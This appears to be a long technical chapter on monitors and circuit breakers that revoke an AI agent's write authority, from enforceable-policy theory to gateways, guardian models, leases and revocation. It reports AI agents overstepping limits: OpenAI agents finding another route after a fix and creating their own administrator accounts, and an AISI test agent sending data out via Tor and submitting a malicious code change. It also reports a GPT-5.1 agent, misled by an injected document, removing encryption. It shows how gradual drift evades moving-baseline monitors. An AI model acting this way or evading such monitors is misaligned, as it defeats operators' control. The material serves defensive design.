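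Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays each valid claim exactly once" combines "the agent never pays a claim twice" with "the agent eventually pays each valid claim". A designer can use this to split a broad instruction into a part that a breaker might be able to enforce and a part that needs another remedy, such as a staff member who reviews unanswered claims.

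### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider's main result is that a monitor limited to observing a program's steps and halting it can enforce only safety properties. His argument is based on what information such a monitor has.

The monitor observes a single execution, so it can enforce a policy only if that execution alone shows whether the program has complied. This excludes some security policies. Whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor has no record of that other execution. It can only enforce a stricter substitute, such as the ban on sending after reading.

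The monitor also has no information about the future. If a partial execution violates the policy, the monitor has to intervene immediately, even if a later step would correct the violation, because the program might stop before that step. If an execution violates the policy, the monitor must reject it after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all these requirements is a safety property.

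Halting a program can prevent an event but cannot cause one. If the agent ignores a valid claim, suspending it will not get the customer paid.

Several monitors running together therefore enforce all their policies, so a designer can write many small invariants instead of one large one. Forbidding more executions also never breaks a safety property, so a breaker that trips too easily still enforces its invariant. An agent that never writes anything satisfies "refunds never exceed the payment", so a clean record on such invariants is not evidence that the agent does its job.

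### Events that a breaker can only observe

A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce even some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program halts, so halting it cannot prevent a violation. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit, though the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

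*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this exception into a general test. The paper separates actions that a monitor can prevent, called controllable, from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A policy that forbids a login for three time units after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can block the login even though it can prevent neither the failure nor the passing of time. A policy that requires the system to deliver something within three time units of a request is not enforceable, because the violation happens at a tick of the clock, which the monitor cannot prevent.

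According to their theorem, a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation results from an action the monitor could have prevented. An algorithm must also be able to decide whether the record so far complies, and a system that has done nothing yet must count as compliant. When all three conditions hold, some monitor can enforce the policy.

The shop's invariant fails this test. Suppose a customer pays $100, receives a proper refund of $40 and then disputes the original charge, and the bank takes the $100 back. P falls to zero while R stays at $40, which breaks the invariant without any action by the agent. The breaker can detect this but could not have prevented it. An enforceable version restricts only what the agent does, by requiring that it never issue a refund that would bring R above the current value of P. The shop can still send an alert when a bank reverses a payment, without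 suspending the agent.

A breaker on write authority also controls fewer actions than Schneider's monitor, because a suspended agent can still read. The breaker can enforce "the agent sends nothing after opening a medical file", which is violated by a write, but not "the agent never opens a medical file", which is violated by a read.

### Monitors that change what a program does

A monitor can also respond without halting the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) treats the monitor as a machine that receives a sequence of actions and passes on an edited one. A suppression automaton drops an action and lets the program continue. An insertion automaton adds actions of its own. An edit automaton does both. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) develops the theory of these machines further.

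In the refund example, a suppression automaton drops the third $40 refund and lets the agent carry on, much like a guard. Insertion is useful when the agent leaves a task unfinished. Suppose the agent reserves a replacement kettle before it decides on a refund, and must release the kettle if it pays the refund. If a breaker halts the agent after it pays but before it releases the kettle, the kettle stays reserved. An insertion automaton could add the missing release.

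Bauer and colleagues show that this ability extends the range of enforceable policies only in some systems. If a program may produce any sequence of actions and may stop at any point, an insertion automaton still enforces only safety properties. It can enforce more than these if, for example, every run must end with a visible "stop" signal. The monitor can then wait for the program to release the resource, and insert the release itself if the signal comes first. A timeout can serve as the signal for a program that never finishes.

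A monitor also cannot insert an action it has no means of performing. Bauer and colleagues give the example of an exchange of signed documents in which only one party has signed. The monitor cannot supply the missing signature without the other party's private key. An action inserted by a breaker is also itself a write. A breaker that can release stock or reverse payments therefore needs write authority of its own, and a fault in the breaker can then do damage directly.

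The same paper distinguishes precise from conservative enforcement. A precise monitor ensures that its output complies and leaves every compliant sequence unchanged. A conservative monitor ensures only that its output complies, so it may interfere with harmless behavior. If the shop allowed only one refund per order, up to the amount paid, refunds could never exceed the payment, but the shop would refuse the legitimate second $40 refund as well as the improper third one.

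### When a refused attempt should also suspend the agent

Suppose a guard tests every refund before payment and refuses the third $40 refund. The ledger never shows more than $80, so whether the agent has violated the shop's rule depends on how the rule is phrased. The agent has not broken a rule about committed states, which limits the refunds in the ledger, but it has broken a rule about attempts, which forbids requesting an excessive refund. If the breaker tests only the ledger, a faulty agent can keep making forbidden requests without tripping it.

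Schneider acknowledges that halting a program for attempting a violation may seem "draconian" and considers notifying the program instead, so that it can try something else. He finds that monitors that can either halt or notify enforce exactly the same policies as monitors that can only halt. Basin and colleagues also describe a version of their monitor that answers each request with "permit" or "deny" and lets the system continue after a denial. So if the only aim is to keep the ledger within its limit, a working guard is enough.

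One reason to suspend the agent, and not only refuse the request, is that the guard tests a single condition. An agent that asks for a third refund may be making other mistakes that no guard tests for, such as the Saturday refunds on orders too old to qualify. An agent that keeps working after a refusal can also look for another route, as OpenAI's agents did after the company repaired the package store.

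Language models make ordinary mistakes, and a refusal can correct them. For example, a customer writes twice and the agent requests a duplicate refund. The gateway refuses it with a message that the order is fully refunded, and the agent tells the customer. Suspending the agent for such a mistake would delay everyone else's refunds for no benefit. It would also let any customer halt refunds by talking the agent into one bad request.

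The calculation from the previous section can help decide how many refusals should trigger a suspension. Suppose the agent is faulty on one day in 100. The guard refuses each request from a sound agent with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and refuses every other request from a faulty one, as on the Saturday. After one refusal in two requests, the chance that the agent is faulty is about 5%. After two refusals in four requests, it is about 17%. A faulty agent would get about $1,800 of bad refunds past the guard in the 45 minutes before the manager steps in, while a needless stop costs $200. Suspension is therefore worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, so the shop should tolerate the first refusal and suspend the agent after the second.

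For other conditions, one attempt is enough to justify suspension. A properly working refund agent has no reason to request administrator rights or write to the log of its own actions, so a single attempt at either probably indicates a fault. The right response depends on how often a properly working agent would attempt the same thing, which the shop can estimate from its records of past refusals.

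If a violation is committed despite a guard that should have made it impossible, the breaker should always suspend the agent's authority to write. Either the guard failed or the agent found a way around it, and in both cases the shop no longer knows which of its limits still work.

### An ordered list of invariants

Two designs from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents Agentic Redux, in which agents can propose changes but never make them. Each agent receives only the part of the state it needs. Only the meta-agent, a component with access to the whole state, can change it. Despite its name, the meta-agent decides by following a fixed checklist.

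For each proposal, the meta-agent works out the state that would result and tests it against a list of invariants in a set order. It stops at the first invariant that fails. The meta-agent then either rejects the proposal or escalates it to a person, depending on how the designer wrote that invariant, and leaves the state unchanged either way. If every invariant passes, the new state takes effect. Each decision adds exactly one entry to a permanent log, and a refusal's entry names the invariant that failed.

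The order in which invariants are listed can affect the outcome. If a proposal would break two invariants, one that triggers rejection and one that triggers escalation, a person will consider the proposal only if the escalation invariant is listed first.

Sterling's introductory example is a budget of $100,000 shared by two agents, one of which wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is affordable alone, but together they exceed the budget by $5,000. The meta-agent handles one proposal at a time, so it refuses whichever comes second. (Simultaneous writes are a problem for any breaker.)

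A more realistic case comes from the billing rules of a public health program in Arizona. A patient with more than 90 days of negative drug tests may have three detailed laboratory tests in 90 days. Within 30 days of a positive result, the limit is one every seven days. Sterling describes a patient who has a detailed test on 23 March, which is negative, and a quick screening test on 26 March, which detects opioids. The clinic orders a second detailed test the same day to confirm the result. A billing agent with outdated information would count this as the second of three permitted tests, but the positive screening has moved the patient to the stricter limit, so the program will not pay for it. This is a condition on history, and the meta-agent can test it because the shared state includes the patient's current category and the earlier claims.

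Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, even if the agents are malicious. The proof uses the induction described earlier, and its main step is easy because a change is permitted only if its result passes every test. Any condition on the list is therefore automatically inductive. The proof covers only changes that go through the meta-agent, and it doesn't rule out important harms that the list omits. Sterling estimates that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the formal proofs. Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions, but an independent check would still be valuable.

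The meta-agent acts as a guard, because the agent can make another proposal immediately after a rejection. Escalation to a person is closer to a breaker. Sterling extends the proof to human decisions by assuming that all activity stops until the person decides, so that the decision applies to the current state. The person can approve a change that breaks an invariant, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

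### A governed agent with 273 states

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* takes a different approach and examines every reachable state of a small model. The model represents the rules around an agent that plans, calls tools and learns, and it has 273 reachable states. A program called a checker visits each of them and tests five invariants:

- The agent cannot call a tool without a token that permits that particular action.
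- It stays within its budget.
- It never issues itself write authority.
- When it forgets a fact, it also forgets whatever it derived from that fact.
- It does not drop an obligation when obligations conflict.

All five hold in all 273 states. As a condition on states, the last one can only mean that the agent never discards an obligation, so an agent that kept every obligation and fulfilled none would satisfy it. It sounds like a liveness property because people usually want obligations fulfilled too.

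A checker with a bug might report success whatever the model contained. The paper therefore tests the checker on five deliberately broken models, each of which allows something the invariants forbid. The checker rejects all five and, for each, produces the shortest sequence of steps that leads to a violation. In an earlier model of the same system, with 291 states, the sequence was four steps long for an action that bypassed the token check, five for a token used twice, and eight for an agent that kept acting after its supervisor had stopped it.

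The shop could test its refund automaton the same way. One broken version might compare each refund with $50 and ignore the total. The checker should then find the three refunds of $40, or an equally short sequence such as three of $50. If it reports no violation, the checker is faulty.

### What a model leaves out

Checking every state in a model proves that the model obeys its invariants, but not that the running program does, because the program may differ from the model. The refund automaton pays the customer and raises T in a single step, but in real software these are separate operations. If the payments service pays $40 but its reply gets lost, the gateway may send the request again, and the customer receives $80 while T rises by only 40. If the gateway restarts and sets T back to zero, the customer can collect another $100. The model includes neither lost replies nor restarts, so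 checking its states cannot reveal these faults.

*Falsifiable Release Gates* acknowledges this gap and takes two measures against it. First, developers replay records of the program's behavior through the model, and the build fails if the model rejects one. The paper reports that the model accepted a million such records and rejected one that contained a bypass. But the million records were synthetic and legal by design, so the result shows that the model does not reject proper behavior and reveals little about what the program does in use. Second, monitors test the same invariants on a sample of events in the live system, so they can miss a rare violation.

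The model is also small and leaves out the parts of the system that learn. An action's risk score comes from outside the model, so the check shows that an action needs a token but not that the system grants tokens appropriately. The paper lists inductive proofs, which would remove the limit on size, as a next step. All its results come from the author's own tests, and a planned challenge for outside attackers had not been completed as of July 2026.

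## What a deterministic check guarantees and what it misses

The refund automaton is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer for the same request and running total. Designers of agent controls often list determinism as a guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are right, since a program that allows every request is also deterministic.

### Four separate properties

A useful breaker needs three more properties besides determinism. The shop can test for each of them separately.

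| Property | How the shop could test for it | How the refund breaker could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on the same input | Run the check twice on one recorded request | The check consults a language model whose answers vary |
| Correct verdict | Compare its verdicts with cases that staff have already settled | A programmer compares refunds in dollars with payments in cents |
| Coverage of all harms | List the ways the agent could cost the shop money and look for a check on each | The agent gives money back as store credit, which no check counts |
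| Certainty that the verdict takes effect | Request a forbidden refund on a dummy order and see whether money moves | The agent has its own password for the payments service |

No property in the table implies another. The mistake with dollars and cents lets the agent refund up to 100 times what the customer paid. Running the check twice would never reveal the mistake, because the check gives the same wrong answer both times.

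*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gateway that answers each action an agent proposes with "permit", "defer" or "deny". Fatmi claims that the gateway is deterministic and that no action can bypass it, but treats the question of whether the agent's intention was right as out of scope. The gateway also has a "shadow mode", which records a verdict on every action but enforces none. This is a sensible way to try out new rules, but it provides no protection, even though the verdicts are as repeatable as in normal operation.

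Fatmi also tested whether verdicts take effect when the gateway does enforce them. The component that carries out actions should accept only those with a signed permit, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. Yet Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that 0.07% of actions ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, but if those actions ran, the claim that nothing can bypass the gateway is too strong.

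### What repeatable verdicts are good for

A check is repeatable only if the record contains everything that affects its verdict. Suppose the shop refuses refunds more than 30 days after a purchase. If the program reads the date from the computer's clock, a request that passed in March will fail when an auditor runs it again in June, so the program has to take the date from the record. For the same reason, Fatmi advises against network lookups during a decision. When a manager approves an action, the approval becomes part of the recorded state, and the gateway evaluates the action again.

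Each entry in Fatmi's log has a sequence number, the time, the verdict, the version of the rules, and hashes (short fingerprints computed from data) of the action and the state. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone later changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next entry. Nobody can reconstruct the ledger from its hash, so the shop must also keep the totals themselves to repeat a decision.

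With such a log, an auditor can find out which version of the rules allowed a disputed refund. Fatmi points out that the log proves only what the gateway decided, not what other systems did afterwards. The auditor still needs the payments service's records to learn whether the customer received the money.

The shop can also test a new rule on old requests. If it is considering a limit of $50 per refund, it can run last month's requests through that rule and count the refusals, without running the agent or paying any refunds. The count only estimates the rule's effect, because the agent made those requests under the old rules. If the new rule had refused an $80 refund, the agent might have split it into two of $40, and the record doesn't include those requests.

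A deterministic check is also easier to test. A programmer can test the boundary of a $100 limit with one request each for $99.99, $100 and $100.01. If a monitor randomly missed a certain violation 1% of the time, the programmer would have to repeat that case about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. But predictability also helps attackers, because anyone who discovers a $50 limit can ask for $49.99.

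### Turning requests into a standard form

Language models rarely phrase the same request the same way twice. Fatmi gives three versions of a request to put payments software into live use: the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production," a tool call with the values "deploy", "payments" and "prod", and a tool call with the values "release", "payments" and "production". A rule that requires approval whenever the operation is "deploy" and the environment is "prod" would catch the first tool call but miss the second if it were applied to the raw requests.

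Fatmi's gateway therefore converts every request into a standard form before it applies any rule:

1. It extracts the details that affect the action and discards the agent's explanation.
2. It fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and arranges the fields in a set order.
3. It computes a hash of the result, which identifies the action from then on.

All three requests become the operation "deploy" on the resource "payments" in the environment "production". The form also records who is acting and how much of the system a mistake could affect.

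A rule that compares raw text is deterministic, because it gives the same answer to the same text every time. Fatmi's lemma that no decision made directly on an agent's raw requests can be deterministic is therefore too strong. But an agent could get a different verdict from such a rule just by rephrasing its request, so determinism alone would be of little use with a language model. The standard form addresses this by making the answer consistent across different texts with the same meaning.

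The conversion can produce different standard forms for two requests that mean the same thing, so that one of them escapes a rule, or the same form for two different actions. Fatmi's gateway uses the hash to carry out each approved action only once, unless a rule permits repeats, and in a test with a million copies of one request it never acted twice. This would have stopped the second $80 refund on order 1041. But if a customer returns two identical $40 kettles from one order, the shop owes two identical refunds. Unless the standard form includes a separate number for each returned item, the gateway will treat the second refund as a copy of the first.

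Free text is the hardest input to convert. Fatmi reports that a test of 10,000 requests produced a single hash, but the variants in the paper's worked trace differ only in the order of their fields, an empty extra field and a trailing space. A converter with a fixed vocabulary cannot handle "push payments live" unless somebody has added that phrase. A language model probably could, but it might convert the same sentence differently the next time. It is safer to refuse an unrecognised request and have the agent submit it as a structured tool call.

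### AgentCity's "Deterministic Freeze"

The freeze in *AgentCity* has limits of 40 tool calls and 120 messages, which are simple counts. It also triggers when an agent's output deviates from its usual behavior by more than two standard deviations. That threshold is fixed too, but the measure of deviation it depends on is much less certain than a count.

A monitor calculates this score using an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor then measures how far the agent's new output is from its recent outputs. The design specifies two embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Voyage AI, to reduce the risk that an error in one distorts the result. In the paper's example, an agent scores 1.4 partway through a task and continues. If it had scored 2.8 at a later step, the system would have frozen it, and a person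 would have decided whether the task should resume or fail.

Comparing 2.8 with 2 is deterministic, but to reproduce the whole verdict, an auditor would also need the agent's output, the exact versions of both embedding models and the baseline at that moment. *AgentCity* claims that the threshold gives a false alarm 2.28% of the time. That is the share of a normal distribution more than two standard deviations above its mean, so the claim holds only if the scores are normally distributed.

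Even an accurate score measures only how unusual an output is, which may have little to do with harm. The duplicate refund on order 1041 was almost identical to the proper refund before it, so it probably would have scored very low. A harmless output, such as an agent's first reply to a customer in Portuguese, might well score higher.

Any tolerance also lets small deviations through. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) acknowledges this in its example of a check on whether an agent's behavior still matches its record. The agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the check allows deviations of up to three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert, but one of 230 does not.

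If the baseline is recalculated from recent behavior, many small deviations can add up to a large one without triggering the check. Suppose the shop applies a two-standard-deviation rule to the agent's average refund each day and uses the previous 30 days as the baseline. The average alternates between $45 and $55, so its mean is $50 and its standard deviation is $5. It then starts to rise by 25 cents a day. After 200 days the agent refunds about $100 on average, twice as much as before, but the daily average has never been as much as 1.7 standard deviations above the baseline mean. If the same increase had happened overnight, the average would have been about 10 standard deviations above it.

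The drift escapes detection because it raises both the baseline's mean and its standard deviation. If the average rises by the same step every day for longer than the window, with no other variation, the newest value is always 15.5 steps above the mean of the previous 30. Their standard deviation is about 8.7 steps, so the score is about 1.8 whether the step is one cent or ten dollars. *AgentCity* measures distances between texts instead of dollars, but its baseline can follow a gradual change in the same way.

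A fixed baseline of $50 would have tripped the breaker after about three weeks. But legitimate changes, such as a rise in the shop's prices, would eventually trip it too, so somebody would have to approve a new baseline from time to time. The shop could also use a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed one to catch slow drift.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a related design, a graded response for agents that gradually stop refusing harmful requests under repeated pressure. If an agent deviated from its baseline by more than one standard deviation, the system would log it and monitor the agent more closely. A larger deviation would leave the agent with fewer tools and require a person to approve its most consequential actions, and a critical one would freeze it. The paper leaves the details of the monitoring to future work, including the most important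 one, whether the baseline stays fixed. If the baseline moves with the agent, a slow decline might never trigger even the lowest level of response.

### When information is missing

Suppose the ledger is offline when the agent requests a $40 refund on a $100 order. If the program uses zero for the missing refund total, the request passes, even if the shop has already refunded the full $100. A database query can produce the same mistake. In SQL, the usual database query language, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false. A search for orders whose refunds exceed their payments will therefore skip any order whose refund total is missing, and a breaker that trips only when the search finds an order will not trip for it.

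*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decision rule for agents that edit engineering designs. The rule keeps separate lists of confirmed violations and of required facts that are still unknown.

| Confirmed violations | Unknown required facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | Any number | Negative |
| None | At least one | Unresolved |
| None | None | Positive, if every mandatory check is accounted for |

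The condition in the last row covers the case where no check has run. If the shop's list of invariants fails to load, the program finds no violations and no unknown facts, so a careless design would report that everything had passed.

Wang and colleagues also require evidence that a change has happened. In their main example, an agent redesigning a battery's cooling plate has to widen the channels from 1.5 to 1.6 millimeters. The design software may save the file and report success even though the channels are still 1.5 millimeters wide. The check must therefore read the width from the saved file, much as the shop's monitor reads the ledger, not the agent's summary.

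Their own prototype did not fully follow these rules. A counterexample involving a bracket design exposed gaps in two of their twelve invariants: that a tool's success message does not prove the intended effect, and that a required but unknown fact never counts as satisfied by default. The problem arose in an adapter, code that translates one program's output into another's input.

One program might report that a part's mounting interface has not been preserved, while the next program looks for the same fact under a different name. If the adapter between them does not recognise the first name, it can lose a confirmed violation and leave an empty field. The specification by Wang and colleagues therefore requires the adapter to pass on every negative fact it recognises and to count a missing field or an unfamiliar value as unknown. This rule can still let a known violation be recorded as unknown,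 but it prevents the adapter from turning an unknown into approval.

In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues' system made no hazardous changes in 29 cases. If those cases had been random samples of real use, the true rate of hazardous changes could still have been almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. But they chose the cases to test conformance with their specification, and they warn against reading the result as a probability of safety.

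An unknown result should block a write, but it need not trip the latch. If the ledger is offline for a minute, the gateway can refuse refunds until it returns and then allow them again, because there is no violation for a manager to investigate. Fatmi's gateway handles failures similarly. It denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials with a timeout or an activated kill switch.

### How much fixed checks catch

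A deterministic check can detect only harm that is visible in its input. In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) measured the effect of giving a check different inputs. The test cases were changes to servers' encryption settings. Some servers offer post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers. If a change removes this protection, the server still starts, passes its tests and serves its users. The harm comes years later, if someone who has recorded the traffic can decrypt it.

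Han compared three checks on six changes that removed the protection. A check that read the configuration file caught two, and one that read the settings the server software reported as active caught four. The third check, which connected to the server and looked at the encryption the two sides had agreed on, caught all six. Han constructed these cases, so the results do not estimate how often each check would succeed in practice, but they show that a check can reliably evaluate its input and still miss the harm because the input is too far removed from that harm.

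In one of Han's examples, two websites share a server, and the configuration file specifies post-quantum encryption for one of them. The server software accepts the file and lists the setting correctly. But visitors to that site still get the older encryption, because the server uses the default site's settings to choose the method before it identifies which site they want.

The encryption depends on the client as well as the server, and two families of client programs support different post-quantum methods. Even the check that caught all six will miss the removal of one family's method if it always connects as a client from the other. To catch either removal, it would have to connect several times, as different clients.

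Han also used the history of real projects to try to measure how often this check would reject harmless changes, but the sample fell short of the minimum set in advance. The rate of false trips that comes with the check's better coverage is therefore unknown.

Existing audit tools were no better as inputs for a breaker. Across seven configurations, none of the five summary scores that these tools provide to other programs changed when the post-quantum protection was lost, so a breaker that read only the score would never have tripped. The tools that connected to the server detected which encryption it used, but their scores did not include this information.

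Han gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 a document that blamed the post-quantum method for connection failures and recommended the older one. The agent removed the post-quantum protection in 40 of 40 trials, and in none of 40 when the document contained no such advice. A publicly available detector did not reduce the number of removals, but a policy in the agent's instructions reduced it to zero. Claude Sonnet 5 did not remove the protection in any of 30 trials, even without a defense.

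Han scored the agents with a deterministic program and tested separately whether its verdicts were correct. Two people labelled 216 cases without seeing the program's verdicts, and a third resolved their few disagreements. The program matched the final labels in every class of violation. Han describes this as agreement with a rule fixed in advance, which does not prove that the rule captures everything that matters.

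### What a model can judge and a rule cannot

Some harms can't be described simply enough for a program to test for them. If the refund agent writes to a customer, "We'll send you a full refund next week," it has made a promise that the shop may have to keep, but it hasn't added a row to the ledger. A rule could search for the words "full refund", but it would also block "We can't offer a full refund" and miss "You'll get every penny back." A language model can usually tell which of these sentences promise a refund.

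A model can also combine evidence from several messages. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a "guardian" model that receives everything an agent has written so far along with its latest message. The guardian returns a suspicion score, and a fixed threshold determines what counts as suspicious. If an agent asks a customer for a card number in one message and for the security code three messages later, a monitor that examines each message alone might flag neither. A programmer could write a rule for this pair, but the model may recognise similar patterns that nobody listed.

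The main argument against letting a model decide alone is that nobody can verify in advance what it will allow. A checker can check every state of a small rule set, but not every text a monitor might receive. A model may also give different verdicts on the same text, and its provider may replace it with a new version, so earlier tests may no longer apply. If the monitor and the agent run on similar models, they may make the same mistakes.

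Attackers can also try to persuade a monitor, because it reads text that they may have written. The document in Han's experiment contained nothing out of place in a real maintenance request. To flag it, a monitor would have had to determine that the technical claim was false or the advice too dangerous to follow. A fixed check on the resulting configuration only had to find that the post-quantum option was missing.

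### Combining a model with fixed rules

The effect of a combination depends mostly on which verdicts the model has the power to change.

| Role of the model | If it wrongly judges a write harmless | If it wrongly judges a write harmful |
|---|---|---|
| It can clear writes that a rule has flagged | The flagged write goes ahead | The write stays blocked, as it would without the model |
| It can stop writes that the rules allow | The write goes ahead, as it would without the model | A harmless write is lost |
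| It supplies a score to a rule | The write may go ahead | The rule may stop a harmless write |

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a model that could clear flagged calls. The first stage flags a tool call if, for example, it falls outside the plan for the user's task or its preconditions are not met. The model, again called a guardian, reviews only those calls. It cleared 23 of 73 harmless calls, mostly requests to read something, and wrongly cleared 1 of 238 malicious ones. The success rate of attacks stayed at 4.1%.

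This is a good exchange for the users, who would otherwise have had to handle those 23 flags. The benefit for whole tasks is less certain, because the share with at least one flag fell by only 3.9 percentage points and the confidence interval extends down to zero. The guardian also could not have reduced the 4.1% by catching attacks the first stage missed, since it never receives unflagged calls.

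The guardian does not receive tool results, so it cannot verify where the details in a call came from, and it tends to leave the flag in place in unclear cases. This restriction also prevents instructions hidden in a web page or an e-mail from reaching the guardian directly through those results.

The model's role in the shop should depend on which rule was tripped. It should not be able to approve refunds that exceed the payment. But if a product recall trips a limit of ten refunds an hour, the model could compare the requests with the recall notice and recommend an exception. It should take the notice from the shop's own records, since a customer could invent one in a message.

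The shop can also let a model block writes that every fixed rule allows, such as the e-mail promising a refund. The theory of enforceable policies implies that extra refusals cannot break an invariant about refunds. But they can delay honest customers, and anyone who learns what triggers the model could set it off on purpose. The shop might therefore have the model hold a single suspicious e-mail for a person to read, and suspend all the agent's writes only under fixed conditions or after repeated warnings.

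## How write authority is taken away

When the refund breaker trips, a program between the agent and the customer's bank has to act on the latch. Where that program sits determines which writes stop.

### Five places to cut

Suppose the breaker trips at 14:06 while the agent is working. Three more refunds are waiting in a job queue, which a separate program processes. The agent has delegated small refunds to a subagent, a second agent running on another server. Both agents and the queue program use copies of one access token, a temporary credential that the payments service accepts as proof of permission. One $80 payment has already reached the bank.

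| Where the breaker cuts | What stops | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The agent's own decisions | The queue, the subagent and every copy of the token |
| Its credentials | Requests that use them, once each service knows of the change | Requests to services that still accept a cached token, and any other credential the agent holds |
| Its network path | Requests that travel along that path | Jobs already waiting on the far side, and a subagent with its own connection |
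| Its link to the model | New decisions by the language model | Scripts and queued jobs that need no model |
| The enforcement point at the resource | Every later write that passes through it, whoever sends it | Writes already accepted, and writes by another route |

Ending the agent's process is the most obvious method, but it is weak because the three queued refunds still go out and the subagent keeps running. Revoking credentials leaves in place any that the operator did not issue, such as the administrator account that OpenAI's agents created for themselves. Cutting the link to the model also stops the subagent if both agents use the same link, but the queued refunds still go out. A gateway directly in front of the payments service blocks both the queued refunds and the subagent's requests, so it is the best of the five places for a breaker.

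Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, according to interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC warns that this may take more than stopping the AI process. It suggests controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. The NCSC published the advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

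The controls that cut an agent's outside connection and its access to the model can be separate switches. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. With no outside connection to cut, the operator needs another way to cut the agent off from the model.

The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. An operator can then revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. OpenAI's staff could not do this when many test runs shared a credential for the package store.

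Removing a system's write authority does not undo a write that another system has already accepted. On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had already submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. AISI stopped all related evaluations, but the proposed change was already public.

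Delegation can also put work outside the operator's control. If a shop's agent passes a task to a courier company's agent, the shop cannot end that agent's process or revoke its credentials. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that lie outside any single organisation's controls. The shop can still require the courier's agent to make any changes to the shop's records through the shop's gateway.

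### How many writes get through

Let r be the number of writes a second, d the time needed to detect a violation, and p the time the suspension takes to propagate, that is, to reach the enforcement point. Let c be the further time for which a service accepts a cached credential. The number of writes that get through is then

N = r(d + p + c).

If a system makes 20 writes a second, and its circuit breaker takes 2 seconds to detect a violation and 1 second to propagate the suspension, 60 writes get through. If a cached credential remains valid for another 300 seconds, 6,060 get through. If each write is an $80 refund, the cached credential raises the loss from $4,800 to $484,800.

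The 300 seconds can arise from an ordinary design. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time but don't check with the issuer whether the token has been revoked. Even if the issuer revokes the token immediately, these services will accept it until it expires.

In this example, detecting the fault in 1 second instead of 2 would prevent only 20 of the 6,060 writes, while reducing the credential's remaining validity to 10 seconds would prevent 5,800. The NCSC recommends the shortest viable lifetime for credentials. It also suggests proxies that add credentials to an agent's requests, so that the agent never sees them and cannot copy them. If the proxy stops adding the credential as soon as it receives the suspension, c falls to zero.

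The formula leaves out queues. If 500 refunds are waiting in a queue that the cut doesn't reach, they add 500 writes to the total. The formula also counts every write equally, although a single command can delete a whole database. Fast revocation doesn't protect against such a command, so the shop needs a guard that blocks it before it runs.

### Authority that expires unless someone renews it

A revocation message can get lost, and the breaker that should send it can crash. A lease does not need the message, because the authority expires at a set time.

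*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) developed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, nobody can change the file without that computer's approval. In the paper's example, a workstation obtains a 10-second lease on a program file. It can use its copy without asking the server until the lease expires, and then it must check again. If someone wants to install a new version while the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

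A breaker can control write authority with leases. The monitor grants the refund agent a 10-second lease and renews it every 5 seconds as long as the invariants hold. If a test fails, the monitor stops renewing the lease, and it runs out. The lease also runs out if the monitor crashes or loses its connection, so the arrangement is fail-closed.

In the worst case, the monitor renews the lease just before it detects a violation. The agent can then write during the 2 seconds of detection time and the full 10 seconds of the lease, which is enough for 240 writes. The monitor can also send a revocation message immediately. That would usually limit the agent to 60 writes, and the lease would still limit it to 240 if the message never arrived.

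Short leases require more renewals, but the added traffic can be small. Gray and Cheriton compared lease terms using a record of file use while a computer rebuilt a program. With a term of zero, the computer had to ask the server at every read. A 10-second term reduced these consistency messages by 90% and total server traffic by 27%, and much longer terms saved little more. Leases can similarly reduce traffic from agents. If 1,000 agents each make 20 writes a second, looking up the latch at every write takes 20,000 lookups a second, while renewing each lease every 5 seconds takes 200 renewals a second. O'Reilly's *Fast Paths and Slow Paths* argues more generally that most actions by autonomous systems should proceed within limits approved in advance, provided that the operator can tighten those limits or withdraw the authority.

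The two sides must also agree on when the lease ends. Gray and Cheriton calculate the time a holder can rely on, t_c, from the term the server grants, t_s:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε).

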